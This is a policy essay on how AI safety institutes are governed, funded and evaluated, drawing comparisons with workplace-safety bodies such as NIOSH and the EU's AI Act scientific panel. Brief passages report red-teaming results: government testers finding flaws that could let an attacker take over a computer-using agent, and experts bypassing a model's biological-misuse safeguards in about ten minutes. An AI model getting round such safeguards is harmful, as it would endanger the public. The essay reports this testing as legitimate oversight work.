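AISI is a directorate of the science department, so its director answers to ministers rather than to a board. In September 2023 the taskforce that became AISI named an advisory board. Its members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, senior national security officials and Helen Stokes-Lampard, who chaired the body representing Britain's medical royal colleges. Ministers appoint AISI's chair, who was at first the technology investor Ian Hogarth. In September 2026 they added a vice-chair, Jade Leung. These people bring expertise and contacts, but none was appointed to represent consumers, workers or the operators of essential services.

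The American centre took in far more outsiders. In November 2023 NIST invited any organisation that could contribute "expertise, products, data and models" to join a consortium (NIST, 2023). Members sign a research agreement and work with NIST on tests and guidelines. In a collection of members' statements published by NIST, the trade association BSA said it was joining more than 200 others. Members included Amazon and Adobe, the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research, universities, California's technology department and the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group.

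The consortium lets its members work together but gives them no control over the centre's budget, leadership or choice of models to test. Its entry requirement also differs from a representative board's. EU-OSHA seats workers because the hazard affects them, while NIST asked what an organisation could contribute. A hospital group with its own data can meet that requirement more easily than a patients' association with two employees.

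Several ministries share control of Japan's institute. It sits inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, but its founders also brought in about ten ministries and agencies, including those for digital affairs, industry, foreign policy, defence and the police, along with public research bodies such as RIKEN. A council of these bodies coordinates the institute's work. The institute can therefore draw on more kinds of knowledge than one department has, such as what the police know about fraud and the defence ministry about cyber attacks, and no single ministry can easily turn it to its own purposes. But so many bodies need time to agree, and because all of them belong to the state or depend on it, the arrangement represents the government well but the public only indirectly.

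### The EU's scientific panel and its alerts

The EU's AI Act separates scientific advice from representation more clearly than the other arrangements do. An advisory forum represents interested groups, and a scientific panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose models.

The Commission appoints the forum's members for two years and can extend their terms to at most four. It must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among companies, small firms and large ones. The law lists industry, start-ups, civil society and academia. It gives permanent seats to the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cyber security and to the three European standards organisations. Trade unions have no reserved places, though they could enter as part of civil society. The forum meets at least twice a year, gives opinions and publishes an annual report.

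The Commission chooses up to 60 experts for the scientific panel through an open call, and they serve renewable two-year terms. Candidates need current scientific or technical expertise and must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The Commission must also seek a fair balance of gender and geography. Members publish a declaration of their interests, may not take instructions from anyone and may not disclose confidential information. The AI Office must have a system for managing conflicts of interest that arise later.

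The panel's strongest instrument is the *qualified alert*, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. It works as follows:

1. The panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a model with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.
2. If the panel lacks information, it can ask the Commission to demand it from the developer. The panel has to justify the request.
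3. The panel sends the AI Office a reasoned alert, with a contact at the developer, the facts and the grounds for concern.
4. The AI Office informs the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states sit. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model.
5. If the evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can use its enforcement powers against the developer. It can also classify the model as one with systemic risk, which brings extra duties.

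This gives independent scientists a formal way to start an investigation, which neither NACOSH nor AISI's advisers have. But step 4 says "may", so the Commission can receive an alert and do nothing. A deadline like the Mine Act's 60 days would at least require it to explain why. The panel also depends on the Commission for documents, so a developer can keep information from the panel if the Commission doesn't request it.

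### Who would hold the workers' seats?

Tripartite boards work because employers and workers had organisations before anyone offered them seats. In December 2024, for instance, the labor secretary gave a labour seat on NACOSH to an official of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and a management seat to one from the National Waste & Recycling Association, according to OSHA (2024). A union can choose a representative, brief her and complain if she performs badly. Its members are exposed to the hazards themselves, and they can strike if negotiations fail. No group affected by AI has all these advantages.

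Developers' staff know the most about unreleased models, so they are useful as informants, given the legal protection that the Commons business committee found lacking. They are less useful as representatives of the people at risk. Few belong to unions, and many own shares in their employer, so they profit from a successful launch. The larger problem is that they are not especially exposed to the harm. Unlike a mason, who breathes the dust he makes, an engineer at OpenAI is no more likely than anyone else to need a hospital whose computers have failed.

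Organisations that deploy AI, such as hospitals and banks, are well organised and often notice trouble early. Whether they should represent those who create a risk or those who bear it depends on the hazard. When criminals use a model to attack a hospital, the hospital is a victim. When a company uses a model to sort job applications, it creates the risk and the applicants bear it, so the company should not hold the seat meant to represent them. Unions could hold that seat for hazards at work, since they already represent employees whose managers use AI to hire, monitor or dismiss them.

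Consumer organisations speak for users and know about misleading advice, privacy and harm to children. However, whether people use AI has little effect on their exposure to the most serious dangers, because a pathogen would infect people who had never opened a chatbot. Users also tend to want models that refuse fewer requests, which can conflict with other people's safety.

Civil society groups have the time and often the knowledge to argue with developers, but their mandate is weak because nobody elected them and they depend on donors. They also disagree about what matters most. Some concentrate on discrimination and privacy, others on AI systems escaping human control, so a minister who chooses the groups largely determines the advice. EU-OSHA avoids this because the employers' and workers' groups propose their own members and the Council appoints them.

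The general public bears most of the risk of a catastrophe but has no organisation to represent it apart from Parliament. One alternative is to appoint ordinary people, selected to reflect the population. In 2002 NICE, which advises the English health service on which treatments to fund, set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public. The council discussed questions of value, such as whether a patient's age should count, and left the clinical evidence to experts. A similar panel could advise ministers on how much risk from AI is acceptable in return for better medicines, without having to judge the design of a test.

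Interested groups should probably have different roles in governing AISI. Operators of essential services, unions and consumer organisations could nominate members of a board that approves its work programme, with a two-thirds rule so that no single group could control it. A citizens' panel could advise on acceptable risk, and independent scientists could review the tests. Developers would attend board meetings without voting. The board's members would still have less leverage than a union, because consumers cannot strike against a laboratory. They would therefore need a binding vote on the programme, since ministers could ignore a body that only gave advice.

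Such a board could also slow AISI down. Its members could not anticipate every model release when agreeing a work programme a year ahead, so the director would need to be able to start urgent tests without a vote.

### When the experts work for the industry

*Capture* happens when a public body comes to serve the interests of the companies it should be checking. AI institutes are vulnerable because so many experts work for those companies or used to. For example, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advised the US president, had 23 members in May 2024, according to its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024). Eleven worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic, and a twelfth ran a software trade association. Six were academics, four led non-profit organisations and one came from the AFL-CIO.

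Yet the document was not especially favorable to industry. It urged the US AI Safety Institute to study bias and social harm as well as technical failures, and it cited reporting that had found little evidence of companies testing their models for social harm. However, it recommended that the government set standards and fund research, and proposed no new duties for companies. That may reflect the members' employers or simply the committee's task of advising the government. A membership list can show that members had an opportunity to influence the recommendations, but it can't establish whether they used it.

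Members of the FDA's advisory committees vote on drugs and disclose their financial ties, so researchers can compare the two. Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (2006). At least one member disclosed a conflict in 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of members were recused. Excluding the conflicted members would have narrowed some margins but not reversed any majority.

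Pham-Kanter found in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) that FDA committee members with financial ties only to the company whose product was under review had a 63% chance of voting for it, against 52% for members without ties. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. This suggests that an AI institute should worry most about an adviser who owns shares in one developer and is asked to judge its model.

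Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt, and EU-OSHA and the EU's scientific panel both publish declarations of interest. But disclosure may not improve the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the students did not correct for it enough. Government scientists may be more sceptical than these students. Even so, a declaration is more useful if it triggers a rule, such as recusal, than if readers have to work out how far to discount the advice.

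*Recusal* means a member takes no part in a decision that affects their own interests. It removes that member's vote, but a respected member can still influence colleagues outside meetings. It also becomes impractical if every member has ties to the same three or four laboratories, because nobody would be left to decide.

The main objection to strict conflict-of-interest rules is that they may exclude the people who know the subject best. The FDA's experience gives this objection some support. In 2007 Congress limited the number of waivers the agency could grant to experts with conflicts, but it repealed the limit in 2012 after complaints that the FDA was struggling to fill advisory committee seats. The problem is likely to be worse in AI, since few people outside the developers have worked on the largest models.

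The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classifies substances by whether they cause cancer, can invite specialists with a conflict of interest to attend its meetings and answer questions. These specialists may not draft the assessment of the cancer data or take part in the classification. AISI could likewise have a developer's engineers explain how a safeguard works and have people without a stake in the company judge whether it is good enough.

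*Cooling-off periods* stop officials from moving straight to a company they have dealt with. The evidence on whether such moves cause bias is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined firms defending its targets had generally pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. An AI tester could likewise impress a future employer by finding weaknesses in its systems.

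A long ban would also make recruitment harder. AISI competes with laboratories that pay far more, and some of its senior staff came from them, including Leung, who had worked at OpenAI. A young researcher may refuse a government job that shuts her out of the industry for two years. AISI would deter fewer recruits if it instead made new staff sell their shares in developers, kept them away from tests of a former employer's models for a year or two, and took them off a company's cases as soon as they started discussing a job there. The government took a similar approach in 2023, when it announced that Hogarth, who had invested in AI companies, had agreed to measures to manage the conflict.

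The evidence for limiting company funding is stronger. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and colleagues, found that studies of drugs and medical devices more often reached favourable conclusions when the manufacturer paid for them. For AI institutes, non-cash contributions are the difficult ones. Developers supply early access, computing credits and engineers' time, and a strict ban would leave an institute with little to test. The institute can at least disclose what each company provides and refuse any contribution that lets the company choose the tests or approve the results.

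These rules do not protect a committee from the politician who appoints it. According to Public Citizen, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed every member of the federal vaccine committee in 2025 and replaced them mostly with opponents of vaccination or people without scientific qualifications. The FDA also began holding "expert panels" outside the law on advisory committees. At one on hormone treatment for menopause, the public could not testify and the agency recorded no conflict-of-interest statements from members. The FDA later removed most of the warnings about the treatment. Public Citizen campaigns against the administration's health policy, but readers can judge procedural matters such as the missing disclosures and closed sessions for themselves.

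Canadian law offers a partial remedy by allowing the cabinet to remove the chair of CCOHS only for cause. The other governors and NACOSH's members have no such protection. An AI institute's scientific reviewers should have this protection and staggered terms, so that a new minister would inherit most of the panel.

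## Legal basis, funding and proof of value

Secure terms of office protect individual reviewers, but a government can still dismiss an institute's staff, cut its budget, replace its head or stop it from publishing. The Trump administration dismissed most of NIOSH's staff in 2025 and tried to cut its budget by about 80%. In 2026 it removed the head of the American AI centre and halted the centre's public assessments. NIOSH has a founding statute and duties that courts can enforce, and it got its positions back after nine months, though many staff had left by then. The AI centre has no statute, and in November it still had no permanent head.

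### The layoffs at NIOSH

At the start of April 2025 the health department sent layoff notices to nearly 900 of NIOSH's 1,000 employees, as part of a cost-cutting drive led by Elon Musk. Firefighters, coal miners and makers of medical equipment protested, according to The Independent's *Hundreds of laid-off researchers at US workplace safety center are being reinstated*.

The department brought some people back within weeks, including the staff who screen miners for black lung. A coal miner had sued, and in May a federal judge in West Virginia ordered the department to restore the division that runs the screening, because Congress had required it. WHIO's *Administration reinstates hundreds of health and safety officials who were laid off* reports that most of the others waited until 13 January 2026, when an email revoked the earlier notice. The reversal covered everyone who had not left voluntarily.

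NIOSH's laboratory in Spokane, Washington, has one division for mining and another for dangerous work such as commercial fishing and fighting wildfires. According to The Spokesman-Review's *After 9 months of uncertainty, federal workplace safety agency NIOSH brings back*, union stewards estimated that the mining division had lost about a quarter of its staff and the other division about half, including its director and deputy director. Supervisors said they could not freely fill the vacancies. Jerry Poplin, a senior scientist who left for a university, said that equipment had gone without maintenance, outside partners had lost trust, and some research would never resume. The government had meanwhile paid the Spokane staff to stay at home.

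Three things probably helped NIOSH, and it is hard to say how much each of them mattered.

The legal duties have the clearest effect. They gave the miner grounds to sue, and the screening staff returned eight months before most of their colleagues. But they protect only the work they describe. The law requires NIOSH to offer coal miners X-rays, while its research on fishing boats falls under a much more general mandate. The employees' union argued that the layoffs were illegal because the law requires much of NIOSH's work, but this did not bring the Spokane researchers back in May.

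Employers and unions applied much of the political pressure. Some had practical reasons, since a manufacturer cannot sell a new type of N95 mask without NIOSH's approval.

Members of Congress from both parties also pressed for the staff's return. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican whose district includes Spokane, wrote to Health Secretary Kennedy in April and May, noting that the laboratory served industries the president wanted to promote. The administration had asked Congress for $73.2 million for NIOSH, but the House passed a bill with $366.8 million, slightly more than the year before. The bill also protected the staff in place on 30 March 2025 in seven states. The House voted after the notices had been revoked, so the vote cannot have caused the reversal, although officials may have expected it.

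The department never explained why it dismissed the staff or why it reversed that decision, so crediting the reversal to the courts, the unions or Congress alone is a guess.

### What a statute could not do for the Bureau of Mines

The Bureau of Mines also had a founding statute, but in 1995 Congress voted to close it and funded the closure. About 1,000 employees lost their jobs, and the Bureau stopped work in early 1996. Congress continued to fund mine safety research, which eventually moved to NIOSH. The Spokane laboratory had belonged to the Bureau, so its mining researchers have now gone through two attempts to save money in thirty years.

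A statute therefore protects an institute from ministers better than from the legislature. It would protect AISI less than it protects NIOSH, because a British government usually has a majority in the House of Commons and could repeal the act. Repeal would still take months and require ministers to defend the decision in public, whereas today they could merge AISI into another part of the science department without asking Parliament.

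### The American AI centre

The American centre has no formal authorisation from Congress, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes. The explanatory statement for the 2026 spending bill, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for the centre. The centre's figure is a maximum, so the statement would allow NIST to spend less on it.

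Members of Congress have tried to give the centre a statutory basis since 2024, when committees in both chambers approved bills, but neither became law. Four senators introduced a new version of the Senate bill in February 2026, according to MeriTalk, and the House proposals followed in June.

| Measure | Annual sum for the centre | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 spending bill | Up to $10 million | In effect for fiscal year 2026 |
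| Draft Great American AI Act, June 2026 | $100 million, 2027–2029 | Sponsors split it into 11 bills |
| H.R. 9363, June 2026 | $20 million, 2027–2032 | Passed committee unanimously |
| Amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100 million | Sponsor withdrew it |

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of H.R. 9363, called the bill's $20 million "insufficient" but admitted that nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer reports that the appropriations committee had set a $20 million ceiling, which blocked larger amendments under a House rule. The $20 million would be only an authorisation, meaning permission to spend, and Congress would have to provide the money separately each year.

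The White House does not appear to oppose a larger budget. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte in July that the centre needed more resources to recruit experts who could earn far more in industry, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. But by mid-September the bill had not reached the House floor, and Obernolte was hoping for a December vote on a combined package, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the*.

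Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Supporters who reintroduce one may find it easier to increase the funding, since Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, had said she would support $100 million. However, Congress could give the most important work to another agency. A bipartisan bill introduced on 10 November would make developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would examine the models under rules written by the Commerce Department.

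Two heads of the centre also left in 2026. In April the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, has been acting head since.

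A statute would not necessarily have kept Burns in the post. The director of NIOSH has a six-year term by law, but the health secretary can end it early. To protect the centre's head, Congress would have to limit the grounds for dismissal, as Canada does for the chair of its occupational health centre.

In June, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials told the centre to stop releasing its model assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI security, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which relied on unnamed sources. ABC News reported in November that publication had still not resumed and that members of Congress had been asking why since August.

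Security concerns can justify removing dangerous details from a report, and perhaps delaying it until the developer has fixed the weakness, but they do not obviously justify withholding every finding for five months.

The centre can still publish general guidance. In October it joined two security agencies in issuing ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Unlike a model assessment, such guidance does not show the public how a particular company's product performed.

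If a bill only established the centre, the same officials would still make these decisions. The bill would also need to set a deadline for publishing each assessment and require the centre to tell a congressional committee whenever it withheld details.

### AISI's money and the statutes elsewhere

AISI has no statute either, but it is much better funded. ABC News puts the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. Transformer puts the ratio lower, at almost six to one, because it counts half of a two-year government loan of $10 million among the American centre's funds. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. NIOSH would receive $366.8 million under the House bill, more than four times as much as AISI, but it covers every workplace hazard in the United States.

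AISI depends on political support for its resources. It began under a Conservative government in 2023 and has so far kept that support under Labour, which took office in 2024. That is a better record than the American centre's, but ministers have not yet had to choose between AISI and something they wanted more. AISI also has no legal right to publish. Burnham asked for the release of its November letter, but another prime minister might have kept it private.

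South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows but does not require the science minister to run an AI safety institute. A minister who lost interest could probably let the institute decline without breaking the law. The EU's AI Office is more secure because the AI Act gives the Commission duties towards developers that someone has to carry out. As with coal miners' X-rays, cutting the staff would visibly leave a legal duty unmet.

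### Taxes, insurance contributions and levies

NIOSH, AISI and the American centre are funded from general taxation. This spreads the cost over everyone who benefits and keeps the institutes financially independent of the companies they study. But they have to compete with hospitals and defence for money every year, and a government can keep them open while leaving them too little money to do their work.

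France and Quebec fund their research institutes through employers' insurance contributions. French employers pay into the accident branch of social security, which compensates injured workers, and a prevention fund within that branch finances INRS. Quebec's compensation board collects premiums from employers and provides most of the IRSST's money. Insurers have a reason to fund research because they save money when fewer workers are hurt. Large French employers benefit too, since their contribution rates depend on their own accident costs.

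This arrangement gives an institute a steadier income, though not complete independence. The French state still has a say in the fund's budget, and employers who want lower contributions can press for less research. The joint boards in both places also let employers influence how the institutes spend the money.

AI has no comparable insurance scheme, so a government would have to create a levy. Obernolte thinks the American centre will need $100 million a year, which would be $20 million each if five large developers split it equally. They could afford that but a start-up could not, so shares would have to rise with revenue or with the computing power used for training. Revenue would be a poor measure for a developer that gives its models away, because criminals can misuse a free model as easily as a paid one.

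A levy would make an institute less dependent on annual budget decisions, and its income would grow with the industry. But it would not reproduce the French incentive. An accident insurer recovers part of its money through lower claims, while a developer saves little by preventing an attack on a hospital unless it is liable for the damage. Developers might therefore treat the levy as a tax and lobby to keep it low.

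Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees to review their products, in return for targets on how quickly it decides. The fees allowed the FDA to hire many more reviewers. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their data. An AI institute that depended on fees could face similar pressure to finish its tests by launch day. Parliament or Congress should set the levy without negotiating test deadlines with those who pay it.

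Under American law, the FDA may collect the industry's fees only if Congress keeps the agency's ordinary funding above a minimum, so legislators cannot simply replace public money with the fees. An AI levy would need the same safeguard.

Pooled money could also pay for evaluators outside government. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, because AI developers now either test their own models or choose who tests them. An evaluator paid from a common fund would not lose its next contract for reporting unfavorable results.

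### How reviewers scored NIOSH

Steady funding is easier to defend if an institute can show what it achieves. Between 2006 and 2009, committees of the National Academies reviewed eight NIOSH programmes and scored each from 1 to 5 for relevance and for impact.

The relevance score measured whether a programme studied the most important hazards and worked to get its findings into use. To score 5, its research had to be in the highest-priority areas and closely connected to better protection at work. For impact, a programme scored 5 for a major contribution to workers' health and safety, 4 for a more moderate one, and 3 if its work was likely to bring improvements but had no well-accepted results yet.

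The respiratory disease programme received 5 for relevance and 4 for impact. Mining received 4 for both, and agriculture, forestry and fishing received 4 for relevance and 3 for impact. Even good farm research may never reach the people who work on farms, because many farms are small family businesses that inspectors rarely visit.

The committees traced each programme from its research to its *outputs*, such as reports and new equipment, then to *intermediate outcomes*, such as a regulation or a manufacturer's redesign, and finally to *end outcomes*, meaning fewer injuries and illnesses. For silica, NIOSH's 1974 document was an output and OSHA's 2016 limit was an intermediate outcome. A reviewer in 2008 would have found the document but not the limit, and the fall in silicosis that OSHA expects will take decades more. The method lets reviewers credit useful work before anyone can count the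 lives saved, but it depends on their judgement of which steps will eventually matter, and NIOSH itself supplied much of the evidence.

A stronger test needs a comparison group. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. Because the workplaces were chosen at random, the inspections are the most likely cause of these differences.

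That study measured a regulator's inspections. Research is harder to test this way because once NIOSH publishes a safer saw design, every workshop can use it and none is left for comparison.

### What AI institutes can count

So far, AI institutes' main evidence of their value is the weaknesses that they found and developers fixed. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI said CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Combined with another trick, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

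This is good evidence because the developer had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own product's faults. It also qualifies Transformer's observation that the documents for several 2026 models credit AISI, but not the American centre, with finding weaknesses. The centre had found serious flaws a year earlier, and developers decide which findings to mention. Developers also benefit from praising government testers, because a product that has passed an official examination looks safer.

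On the National Academies' scale, a fixed flaw is an intermediate outcome, which might justify a 3 or a 4 for impact. The number of flaws alone is a poor measure of impact. Testers find fewer flaws as safeguards improve, so a successful institute could appear to be getting worse, and a trivial flaw counts as much as a dangerous one. A more informative record would include how serious each flaw was, whether the developer already knew about it, how long the repair took and whether the repair survived a second attack.

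Another possible measure is the effort needed to defeat a model's safeguards. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way past one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The second model was probably harder to misuse for help with a weapon, which is closer to what the public cares about than a list of flaws. But the developers built those protections and have their own testers, so AISI cannot take credit for all of the improvement.

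None of this reveals how many attacks did not happen. Suppose a catastrophic AI-assisted attack would cost $100 billion. AISI's budget of about $80 million would pay for itself if its work lowered the yearly chance of such an attack by 0.08 percentage points:

$80 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.0008, or 0.08%

The 0.08-point reduction AISI needs to cover its cost seems modest, which explains why governments are willing to pay. But nobody can distinguish it from a reduction of 0.008 points, at which AISI would cost ten times what it saves. Years without a catastrophe would not settle the question, since they would be likely either way.

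Comparing tested models with untested ones would not help much either. AISI tests the most capable models, which criminals also most want to use, so tested models could be involved in more attacks even if the tests made them safer.

For ordinary cyber attacks, however, AISI could borrow from the California study. It could give advice on defending against a new kind of AI-assisted break-in to a randomly chosen half of the hospitals that want it, and to the rest three months later, then compare the number of successful attacks on the two groups. Withholding urgent warnings would be wrong, so this would suit only advice that AISI could not deliver to everyone at once, such as help from its own staff.

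## How practitioners are trained and certified

AISI cannot send its own staff to every hospital, so most of its findings will be useful only if other people know how to apply them. Workplace safety institutes train specialists to apply theirs and test them on some skills. The AI field has short fellowships, free software and private certificates, but apparently no public body tests AI evaluators the way NIOSH tests doctors who read chest X-rays.

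### What different people need to be able to do

| Group | In a stone workshop | With an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists who assess the hazard | Sample the air, estimate each mason's exposure, recommend controls | Design tests, get the model's best performance, judge how far to trust the result |
| Inspectors | Recognise a violation and collect evidence that will stand up in court | Compare a developer's records and safeguards with its legal duties |
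| Managers | Buy wet saws, stop work when the ventilation fails | Delay a launch, restrict access, shut down an agent |
| People exposed | Use the equipment properly, notice when it fails, know whom to tell | Recognise a suspicious message, keep the evidence, report it |

Specialists need the longest training because they handle cases that no rule covers. Regulators usually train their own inspectors, as OSHA does at the institute it runs near Chicago. Managers need less science, but they have to understand a finding well enough to spend money acting on it.

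Workers exposed to hazards need short, practical lessons. A mason should know why dry sawing is dangerous and that the law protects him if he complains, but he does not have to calculate a dose. OSHA funds such lessons through Susan Harwood grants to unions, employers' associations, colleges and community groups. The courses cover hazards, ways to control them and workers' rights, mainly for small businesses in dangerous industries (US Department of Labor, 2026). *Harwood Health, Safety Grants Awarded* (gHale, 2026) reported in October 2026 that 67 organisations would share $10.2 million, an average of about $152,000.

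### NIOSH's Education and Research Centers

The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires the government to provide "an adequate supply of qualified personnel". NIOSH meets this duty mainly by funding university programmes called Education and Research Centers. The centres, some of which span two universities, teach graduate students, do research and run courses for people already working in the field.

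NIOSH funded the first education and research centres in 1977. There were nine that year according to one NIOSH account, and 11 according to an older one. The number had reached 14 by 1985 and is now 18. According to NIOSH's *Education and Research Centers*, the centres teach four core disciplines: industrial hygiene (measuring and controlling exposure), occupational medicine, occupational health nursing and occupational safety. Many also teach related subjects, such as ergonomics or mining safety.

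Students learn in workplaces as well as classrooms. The New York and New Jersey centre takes students from different disciplines on a five-day tour of workplaces, and they analyse each one in mixed teams. The sites have included granite works in Vermont and steelworks in Pittsburgh. A nursing student at the Florida centre noticed that her employer was testing the fit of respirator masks incorrectly. She spoke up, and the employer repeated the tests.

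NIOSH has reported 11,618 graduates between 1977 and 2020, about 270 a year, but also more than 20,000 since 1977. The larger figure probably includes more kinds of trainee, because the centres are very unlikely to have produced 8,000 graduates in the few years since 2020. In 2004 NIOSH said the centres and 42 smaller training grants together produced about 600 professionals a year.

The share of new specialists trained at NIOSH's education and research centres is also uncertain. FMLink's *NIOSH Opens 16th Education And Research Center* put it at almost half of new specialists with postgraduate training, but there were only 16 centres then. In 2006 NIOSH was funding 23 of the country's 31 residency programmes in occupational medicine, but it found its share in industrial hygiene and safety hard to assess.

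Far more people take the centres' short courses than their degrees. Each centre had to teach at least 400 people a year in the mid-2000s, and together they taught more than 35,000 in 2005–06, according to NIOSH. These courses let the centres pass on new findings before the next class graduates.

The centres compete for their grants, which last three years for a new centre and five for a renewal. ISHN's *NIOSH core functions face elimination in FY27 funding proposal* reports that they had $32 million in fiscal year 2026, or nearly $1.8 million each, and that the administration proposed no funding for them in 2027. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Awards $8.5 Million for Occupational Safety and Health Training* (2026) reports that NIOSH nevertheless awarded the Colorado centre $8.5 million in September to continue training until 2031. The legal duty to provide qualified people does not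 specify how many, so a government could close centres without obviously breaking the law.

### Institutes that teach their own courses

The Finnish Institute of Occupational Health is a state research institute, but the state pays for only part of its work, so it also sells training and advice to employers. The courses keep its researchers in touch with workplaces and show them which advice people find impractical. But an employer who dislikes a critical teacher can buy next year's course elsewhere, and a popular course may take staff away from research that nobody will pay for. These pressures are a reason for caution, but they are not evidence that the institute has softened its findings.

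France's INRS limits the problem by leaving much of the teaching to others. For workplace first-aiders, for example, it writes the syllabus and certifies the people who train the instructors, while approved organisations teach most of the courses. Its insurance funding also makes it less dependent on sales.

The French arrangement would suit AISI better. If AISI sold courses to developers, it would earn money from the companies whose models it tests. It could instead write a syllabus and an examination and let universities charge for the teaching.

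### B Readers: testing a skill

Inhaled coal and silica dust cause small spots on chest X-rays. Doctors grade the spots by comparing each image with a standard set from the International Labour Office (ILO). In the early 1970s, studies of miners' screening found that doctors disagreed too much about the same X-rays. NIOSH therefore began the B Reader Program in 1974 to train and test doctors in grading them.

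A simple example shows why disagreement matters. Suppose 20 of 1,000 miners have black lung, and two doctors would each correctly identify 18 of them. One doctor wrongly marks 2% of the 980 healthy miners as ill, and the other marks 5%:

18 + 0.02 × 980 ≈ 38 cases

18 + 0.05 × 980 = 67 cases

If the second doctor replaced the first, black lung would appear to have risen by about three-quarters, although nobody's lungs had changed.

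The percentage of X-rays on which two doctors agree can be misleading. If each doctor marked 5% of X-rays at random, they would still agree on 90.5% of them, because both would call most of them clear. Statisticians use *Cohen's kappa* to correct for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the result by the most that the doctors could have gained over chance. Two doctors who agree on 95% of X-rays would score:

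(0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

A score of 1 would be perfect agreement, so these doctors are less consistent than 95% suggests.

For many years candidates had to classify 125 X-rays. According to NIOSH, the current examination, which it updated with the American College of Radiology, has 72 images and grades five areas, including the concepts behind the ILO system. From 1987 to 2018 the average pass rate was 40.4% for new candidates and 82.6% for B Readers renewing their certification.

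According to NIOSH, B Readers lose their certification if they do not pass a new test before it expires. Under the rules the CDC described in 2008, certification lasted four years and the retest had only 50 X-rays. Roughly one renewal attempt in six failed, which suggests that retesting is worthwhile, though some of those failures may reflect bad luck with a particular set of images.

*The NIOSH B Reader Certification Program* (1992) found evidence of substantial variability in how certified readers interpret X-rays, and NIOSH has warned that using B Readers does not by itself ensure good data. Its screening programme for coal miners therefore has more than one doctor read each X-ray.

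Passing an examination also does not make a reader impartial. *Comparison of "B" Readers' Interpretations of Chest Radiographs for Asbestos Related Changes* (Gitlin et al., 2004) compares two sets of readings of 492 X-rays from asbestos lawsuits. Readers working for the plaintiffs' lawyers had found signs of possible disease in 95.9% of the X-rays. Independent B Readers, who did not know where the X-rays came from, found them in 4.5%. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain such a large gap. An AI auditor hired by the developer has the opposite incentive, to report too few problems.

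A difficult examination can also leave too few people to do the work. The number of B Readers has fallen since the mid-1990s, while newer dust rules require more X-rays. When regulators consulted the public on such rules, some people doubted there were enough readers, and one suggestion was to let nurse practitioners and physician assistants take the test.

### Does training protect people?

The best evidence on training workers comes from *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Occupational Health & Safety Training* (Robson, Stephenson, Schulte and colleagues, 2012), which found 22 randomised trials published between 1996 and 2007. The trials gave strong evidence that training changes how workers behave, but insufficient evidence that it reduces symptoms, injuries or illness.

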